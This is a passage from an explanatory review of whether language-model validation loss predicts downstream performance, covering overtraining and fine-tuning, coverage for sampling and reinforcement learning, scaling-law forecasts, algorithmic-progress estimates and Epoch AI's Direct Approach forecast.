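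Before fine-tuning, more training always gave better scores. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC. This put it at the level of a checkpoint with half as much training. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but they may not have trained for long enough to show one. Their training reached only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model's decline began near 2,500.

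All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate kept falling, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as token count. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, perplexity rose more in models trained on more tokens. Eventually this extra sensitivity outweighed the benefit of further training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

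Even with the learning rate that was best for the new task, 30-million-parameter models eventually got worse perplexity on the original web text for four of six fine-tuning datasets, and worse perplexity on the new task for two. A lower learning rate protected the model's existing knowledge but could leave it worse at the new task.

A simple linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its training data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ from the error. But if someone then adds noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to the parameters of a network of width $d$, the new feature also adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the error. The total change is

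$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma.$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 removes 4 units of error and adds 1. Learning a feature of strength 0.1 removes 0.01 and adds 0.05, so the error increases overall. Features learned later are weaker, so past some point each new one increases the disturbed network's error.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attributed catastrophic overtraining more to the falling learning rate than to the number of tokens. They estimated sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by adding noise to a model's parameters and measuring how much its predictions changed. The developers of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion) had kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose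 steeply once it was lowered. In SmolLM3, knowledge loss in fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this timing doesn't prove causation. The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because it was zero in all of Springer's small runs and the longer ones were still more sensitive. Longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so both accounts could be partly right. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) more directly supports the role of sharpness. In models with 60 million parameters, an optimiser that seeks flat minima delayed the harm from over-training. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay also improved the balance between learning new material and forgetting old, even when they made the pre-training loss worse.

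Longer training made Liu and colleagues' models flatter but Springer and colleagues' models sharper. Springer and colleagues see no contradiction, since Liu's models trained past convergence and web-scale models rarely converge. The learning rate may also explain the difference, because Liu's theorem assumes a constant one. Flatness must also help in more than one way. A flat model can lose less of its performance when fine-tuning changes its parameters, but linear probes leave the parameters unchanged, so the benefit Liu and colleagues measured must come from the representations themselves.

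### Molecules and brain recordings

Flatness did not predict performance in models of molecules. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained transformers on molecules written as strings of symbols. They followed one model with 4.9 million parameters through four passes over its data. Its loss on held-out molecules kept falling, but in 26 of 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's chemical properties, lower loss went with worse linear-probe results. Results after fine-tuning levelled off early. Making the model larger, however, usually improved both loss and task results. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of flatness, predicted performance no more reliably than the loss did.

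*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes a similar decline in models of EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One model averaged 59.05% on 23 tasks when fine-tuned from its best checkpoint, and 57.07% from its last checkpoint. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its scores on those same tasks, which exaggerates the gap. They also report that task scores can fall while "pretraining loss" improves. If this is loss on the training recordings, the cause could be ordinary overfitting, which can't explain the chemistry result.

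When the EEG study compared linear probes with full fine-tuning, 80 of 325 pairs of models changed order between the two methods. Liu's results rely heavily on linear probes, so the differences they show may not be the same size after fine-tuning.

### Better translation loss, worse translations

Even loss on the task itself can improve while the model's output gets worse. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pre-trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on web text in one or two languages. They saved it at several points and fine-tuned each version to translate. They measured each version's loss on reference translations and its BLEU score, which counts how many short word sequences in the translation also occur in the reference.

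They scored how well the pre-training text matched a translation task by

$$A = P_s P_t + 0.7\,P_s + 0.8\,P_t,$$

where $P_s$ and $P_t$ are the shares of the text in the source and target languages. For translation from English to French, an even mixture of the two scores 1 and English alone scores 0.7.

With the even mixture, loss and BLEU both improved smoothly as pre-training went on. With English alone, the loss on French translations kept improving, but BLEU and COMET, which both measure translation quality, began to fluctuate and sometimes fell. A developer who looked only at the loss would have kept adding English text that no longer helped.

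This happened when the fine-tuning set was small, at 42 or 210 million tokens. With the full 21 billion, pre-training made little difference to BLEU. The problem also occurred only for translation into French. Pre-training on English alone didn't cause it for translation into German or Romanian. Pre-training on French or Romanian alone didn't cause it for translation from English to German, even though the matching score there is zero. A poor match therefore makes the problem possible, but the score doesn't predict when it will occur.

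One likely reason for the disagreement is that the loss measures how well the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, while BLEU scores text the model has written by itself, including any effects of its earlier mistakes. Isik and colleagues ruled out a simpler cause, BLEU's penalty for translations that are too short, because it never applied.

### Giving the right answer enough probability

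Developers often improve a model by sampling many answers from it. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the model generates $N$ answers and a checker keeps the best. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Both methods need the model to give a good answer enough probability that it appears among the samples.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, formalised this. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ drawn from the data, let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the answer's probability in the data and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ its probability under the model. The coverage profile is

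$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \geq N\right].$$

It is the share of answers whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of at least $N$, so a lower value is better, despite its name.

Suppose every question has one right answer, and the data always contain that answer. One hypothetical model assigns the right answer a probability of 2% on every question. Another assigns it 90% on three quarters of the questions and one in a million on the rest.

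| | Always 2% | Mostly 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per answer, in nats | 3.91 | 3.53 |
| Solved in one attempt | 2% | 67.5% |
| Solved within 100 attempts | 87% | 75% |
| Solved within 500 attempts | almost 100% | 75% |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ | 0 | 0.25 |

The second model has the lower loss and does far better with one attempt per question. But it will almost never receive a reward on a quarter of the questions, while the first can learn from all of them.

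A low enough loss does guarantee good coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \leq \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\ln N - 1},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the amount by which the model's loss on a whole answer exceeds the lowest possible. For long answers the guarantee is empty. An excess of just 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and with $N = 100$ the bound is then 2.8, which is useless for a share that can't be above 1.

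High loss doesn't imply bad coverage either. A model that gives zero probability to an answer occurring once in 10,000 cases has infinite average loss, but that is the only case it fails to cover. Chen and colleagues' main theorem is that, if some available model matches the data exactly, training to predict text can achieve good coverage with less data than it needs to achieve a low total loss. This would explain why pre-training prepares models for later stages as well as it does.

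In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, excess loss fell throughout training, but coverage got worse late on. Coverage predicted success better than loss when the model was allowed many attempts. Nobody can compute coverage directly for natural text, because the true probabilities are unknown, so Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament between saved checkpoints. For each pair, one counts how often each checkpoint gives a held-out answer at least $N$ times the probability the other gives it. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count against it, across all rivals, is lowest. They prove the link between coverage and best-of-$N$ sampling, but say that the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning remain unclear.

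### Does loss predict results after reinforcement learning?

Tests from 2026 partly support the emphasis on coverage. They often use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different stages of pre-training and found that those with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards. In robot control, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that among checkpoints with similar success in one attempt, those that did better with many attempts usually gained more from reinforcement learning. However, this measure could not rank the full set of checkpoints, which included much earlier and weaker ones.

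*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that higher scores after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, do not reliably lead to higher scores after reinforcement learning. Held-out loss and pass@k with many attempts predicted those later scores better.

The most systematic test supports loss as a predictor of performance after fine-tuning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the moves in human chess games. They fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding only completely correct solutions. Models with lower loss on held-out games tended to solve more puzzles in one attempt after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was −0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning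 they considered and −0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted these results better than it predicted scores after supervised fine-tuning alone.

They found a similar pattern in 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model. Each was first trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and then on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. That is at most 200 tokens per parameter, far below the range in which OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune.

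The chess models shared a basic architecture and a source of games but differed in size and length of training. Du and colleagues had already found that these two factors hardly affect task scores at a given loss. Shen and colleagues did not compare weight decays or optimisers, so their correlations are compatible with Han and Liu's results. A strong correlation over a wide range of losses can also hide differences between models with nearly equal losses, as in the study by Narang and colleagues.

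The result was also less clear when the models had 16 attempts per puzzle. Reinforcement learning then helped the smallest, 20-million-parameter model but left the larger ones almost unchanged or slightly worse, and more pre-training often helped more. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the probability of some correct moves that had started below 5%, but also of wrong moves that the model already preferred.

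## Forecasts that run through validation loss

Developers want to know how well a large model will do on tasks before they pay to train it. They often forecast this in two steps. A scaling law predicts the model's loss from its size and the amount of training text, and a second curve converts the predicted loss into a task score. Researchers usually fit both curves to small models, so they have to assume that the relationship between loss and scores will hold for the large one.

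### Predicting a score in two steps

According to Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Meta used this method to forecast Llama 3's accuracy on one test, ARC-Challenge. Their own study applied it to eight tests with much less compute. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small transformers, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and 20 to 200 training tokens per parameter. They used the results to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two large models, and the 13-billion-parameter model took about 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder.

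They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to answer loss, measured in bits per byte. They then used about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder to fit an S-shaped curve, $f(L)$, to each test. They also tried ordinary validation loss on C4 in place of answer loss. The table gives the errors in percentage points of accuracy. PIQA is a test of everyday physical reasoning.

| Test | Questions | 7B model, answer loss | 7B model, C4 loss | 13B model, answer loss | 13B model, C4 loss |
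|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| SIQA | 1,954 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Commonsense QA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Average | | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

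Validation loss had a lower average error than answer loss for both models, mainly because answer loss did so badly on the two ARC tests. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend answer loss because it was more accurate on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because they expect C4 loss to work less well for tasks unlike web text. Tests whose answer loss fluctuated more over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model tended to have larger errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, so this noise was a useful warning sign.

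### Where the errors come from

If $\hat L$ is the predicted loss and $L$ the loss the model really reaches, the error in the final forecast has two parts:

$$f(\hat L) - \text{true accuracy} = \big[f(\hat L) - f(L)\big] + \big[f(L) - \text{true accuracy}\big]$$

The first part comes from predicting the wrong loss. The second comes from a curve that doesn't fit the large model, and it would remain even if the loss forecast were perfect.

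The ARC-Easy forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model had both. The scaling law gave an answer loss of about 0.606 bits per byte, which was 13.3% too high, so the true loss was about 0.535. The fitted curve for this test was

$$f(L) = 1 - \frac{0.65}{1+e^{-4.13(L-0.74)}}$$

This gives 76.3% at the predicted loss and 80.5% at the true one, so the error in the predicted loss lowered the forecast by about four points. The model actually scored about 85%, so a better loss forecast could have removed only about half of the total error in the forecast score.

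An error in the loss matters more where the curve is steeper. At the steepest point, an error of 0.01 bits per byte changes the predicted score by 0.9 points on MMLU and 2.3 points on HellaSwag.

The two parts of the error can also partly cancel, so a more accurate loss forecast can make the score forecast worse. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the score forecast was off by 8.9% of the true score when it used the predicted loss and by 23.7% when it used the true loss.

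The curve can shift even within one family of models. In the results above, the models were scored on the loss on each answer. When they had to choose a letter from a list of options instead, the two large models followed different curves, although they shared an architecture and a data mixture. The ladder models could not be used to fit these curves because small models often score at chance in this format. Bhagia and colleagues had to use early checkpoints of the large models instead, covering about half of the training run for the smaller one. The resulting MMLU forecasts were within half a point of the actual scores.

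A new architecture can shift the curve in the same way. In the controlled comparisons by Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), some designs scored ten points or more below an ordinary transformer with the same loss. A developer who fitted the curve to ordinary transformers would overestimate such a design's score by that amount. The developer would need to add models with the new architecture to the ladder, since more ordinary transformers wouldn't correct the error.

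### Other ways to predict scores

One alternative is to leave out the loss and fit task scores directly to computing power. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-4. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, using models with at most about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Krajewski and colleagues propose a similar law for accuracy $Q$ and computing power $C$,

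$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests they rescale $Q$ so that guessing scores 0. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters.

Another approach uses the published scores of existing models. Ruan and colleagues (2024) inferred an underlying scale of capability from many benchmark scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the score that only the best models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. It uses about 7,000 checkpoints and includes the effects of fine-tuning.

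*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fitted curve with a small neural network. The network takes a model's accuracy over the first 20% of its training, along with its losses on 256,000 separate tokens, and predicts accuracy over the rest of the run.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, feed a model worked solutions written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. They record statistics such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions, and give more weight to certain tokens, such as rare ones. This produces 80 measures, and they select or combine the ones that best predict downstream scores.

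The errors below can't be used to rank the methods because the tests differ too much, but each loss-based forecast was evaluated on the same test as the method in its row.

| Method | Test | Result | Loss-based forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run | 2.0% relative error | 6.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Later generations of models on six benchmarks | Coverage error under 2% on four | Not compared |
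| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | The last 80% of training runs, on 66 tasks | 2.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Patel and colleagues | Final accuracy after 18 times as much training, on ten tests | 2.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Patel and colleagues | Ranking 18 reasoning models on unseen tests | Correlation 0.81 | Correlation 0.36 |

Krajewski and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the ladder study, in which Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy in a single step and their average errors rose above 30 points. But the ladder study's formula had seven constants fitted to only 16 final checkpoints, whereas Krajewski's has two constants and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The ladder forecasts also extrapolated much further, up to 200 times the compute of the largest fitted run. It is unknown whether Krajewski's direct law would keep its advantage over that range.

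The 2.0% is also a favourable figure, because Krajewski and colleagues give an average error of 4.7% across all twelve benchmarks and 13.4% on one of the coding tests. Their law doesn't require equal loss to mean equal ability, but it can't be assumed to carry over to new architectures. They trained only ordinary transformers with one recipe, and they warn that the exponents may depend on that recipe.

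Zhang and colleagues define coverage error as the difference between the share of later models that should fall below the boundary and the share that do. Their boundary for mathematics kept rising, so forecasts based on older models were too low. A boundary also shows only what the best developers can achieve at a given budget, not how a particular design will perform.

The loss-based forecasts in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* used the true loss at every point, so their 3.6-point error came entirely from the curve. The error was about four times larger for two unfamiliar model families, Pythia and a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers, than for familiar runs repeated with a new random seed. These families differed from the earlier models in training text and size as well as architecture, so the test can't show how much of the increase architecture caused, but it does show that forecasts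 can have large errors even when the loss is known exactly.

The network's advantage came mainly from having early accuracy as an input. A version without loss information achieved about 90% of the improvement, and the individual token losses supplied the rest. Adding the average loss brought no benefit. Once a training run has started, early task scores therefore seem to be the best check on whether the curve has shifted. They don't help before training starts, or on tasks where the model still scores at chance.

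The correlation for loss in the last row of the table is low partly because of the models tested. Patel and colleagues measured loss on web text for models that had already been trained further for reasoning. That training can change how well a model predicts web pages without making it better or worse at mathematics. Their forecasts of final accuracy came from a single training run, and the new measures were the most accurate on five of the ten tests. They leave open whether the method works for mixture-of-experts models.

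### Computing power saved at equal loss

Forecasts of AI progress often treat better algorithms as extra computing power. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, it counts as doubling the "effective compute" of every future training run.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast this happens. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia text and Penn Treebank, a much older language-modelling benchmark. They then extended the Chinchilla formula so that both penalties shrink with a model's publication date $Y$:

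$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ measure how quickly newer models make better use of their parameters and data. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The preferred version assumes that all architectures share the same scaling exponents. Versions that let the exponents differ fitted almost equally well, so the data weren't enough to determine whether architectures scale at different rates.

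In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers with at most 29 million parameters. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and compared the compute each architecture needed to reach the same remaining loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

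A saving that grows with scale is what different exponents would produce. Suppose the remaining loss is $aC^{-p}$ for the old architecture and $bC^{-q}$ for the new one. At equal loss, the old architecture needs more compute by a factor of

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/p} C_{\text{new}}^{\,q/p-1}$$

If $q$ is larger than $p$, this factor keeps growing. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, for example, it grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

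Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ training operations, which they estimated for 2023 from the trend in compute among notable models. At that scale, the total compute saving since 2012 was 3,360-fold, compared with 22,000-fold using Ho's rate. Most of the saving came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. For small models, they could account for less than a 100-fold saving. The extrapolation goes far beyond the scale of the experiments, and it is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent.

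The measured rate of progress depends on the model used as the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without any new inventions. Compared with an LSTM, these models' efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Compared with a dense transformer, they are twice as efficient at every scale, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

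*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses effective compute to estimate how much AI would improve as algorithms get better. It acknowledges that results like Gundlach's undermine this step, because doubling efficiency may not be equivalent to doubling compute.

Ho et al. and Gundlach et al. both treat an old and a new architecture as equally good when their losses are equal. On Kaplan's compute curve, a difference of 0.1 nats at a loss of 3 nats corresponds to a factor of two in compute. Suppose a new architecture reaches a given loss with a tenth of the compute, but does only as well on tasks as an old-architecture model whose loss is 0.1 nats higher. Its real saving is then about fivefold, and the estimate overstates progress. If it instead does as well as an old model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower, the real saving is about twentyfold, and the estimate understates progress.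 For the move from LSTMs to transformers, the estimate probably understates progress, at least on tasks that require using distant text, where Kaplan's LSTMs fell behind.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) avoids the assumption by comparing models with equal benchmark scores. It attributes only a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency to methods that all developers share, while efficiency differed between developers by up to 61-fold. The compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by up to 8,000-fold, partly because of innovations in individual models. These figures depend on a limited set of benchmarks and exclude reasoning models.

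Loss-based and capability-based estimates of algorithmic progress sometimes agree. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a fixed level of capability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it finds a rate of algorithmic progress close to Ho's, but notes that this estimate comes from only two benchmarks. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. This uncertainty matters for policy because a law that regulates models above a fixed amount of training compute would become outdated much sooner at the higher rate.

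Loss can also make models look closer in ability than they are. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses an argument that cheap models will catch up with the most expensive ones. Better hardware and algorithms help both, and under a power law the gap in loss eventually shrinks to almost nothing, even if spending on the largest models keeps growing exponentially. But it is unclear how much a small gap in loss matters, because on tests with long exact answers, the model with slightly lower loss can succeed often where the other almost always fails.

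### The Direct Approach

One ambitious forecast of this kind uses loss to predict the automation of human work. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) argue that a model can do a task if an expert can't tell its output from a human's. For example, a model can do the work of writing scientific papers if nobody can distinguish its papers from real ones. They use scaling laws to estimate how much training a model would need to reach that point.

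The argument treats the expert as a judge who reads a text and gathers evidence about who wrote it. For an ideal judge reading human text, each token supplies on average $L - E$ nats of evidence, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the irreducible loss. Reaching ten-to-one odds takes $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats, so the judge needs about

$$k = \frac{2.3}{L - E}$$

tokens. As *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* explains, halving the excess loss doubles the length of text the judge has to read.

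Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* turns this into a forecast. By default, it assumes that transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, must fool a human judge for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. It also assumes that a human needs about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge. This figure comes from an internal poll, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective in the model.

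At the middle of that range, about 21,000 tokens, the model's excess loss has to be below $53 \times 2.3 / 21{,}000 \approx 0.006$ nats per token. Chinchilla's was about 0.15. Reaching 0.006 takes roughly $10^{34}$ training operations with the tool's scaling constants, but a few times $10^{31}$, over a hundred times less, with the constants from Epoch AI's own refit of the Chinchilla data. The refit appeared in April 2024, a month after the tool's last listed update. Epoch AI regards the method as giving a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to automate the work that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore lowers its estimates further.

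The method needs the fitted $E$ to be the true entropy of human text. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objects that $E$ is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way, approaches in the limit. Even a small discrepancy would matter. If a transformer could never get closer than 0.01 nats per token to the true entropy, an ideal judge would identify it after about 230 tokens and a human after about 12,000, regardless of compute. The refit alone changed the estimate of $E$ by 0.13 nats. If another architecture had a lower limit, the tool's estimate for transformers would be little help in predicting when that architecture could pass.

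A low excess loss also doesn't guarantee that a model's own writing is hard to tell from human writing, because the loss is measured on human text. A program that printed gibberish 99% of the time and otherwise sampled from a perfect model would have an excess loss under the 0.006 limit on a long text, but almost anyone could identify its output at once.

Less extreme differences could affect real architectures. A model that contradicts figures from earlier in a paper may have the same loss as one that makes slightly odd word choices throughout, but an expert would probably notice the contradictions first. The forecast uses one slowdown factor for all models, which assumes that models with equal loss are equally convincing. Its date would be too early for an architecture with conspicuous mistakes and too late for one whose mistakes readers tend to miss.

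The training text raises a similar problem, because the scaling law comes from general web text but the default task is scientific writing. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* asks whether developers could keep lowering the overall loss by adding text that has little to do with science, without making the model any better at it.

By March 2024, Epoch AI's Direct Approach tool gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2084. Epoch AI presents these as extrapolations of past trends, not as its overall view. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the median was 2036 in May 2023. Epoch AI's list of changes since then includes new estimates of spending and algorithmic progress, but no change to the scaling law.

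The same post compares the tool with forecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tool gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when its inputs were based on the answers of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance when the organisers asked them for that probability directly.
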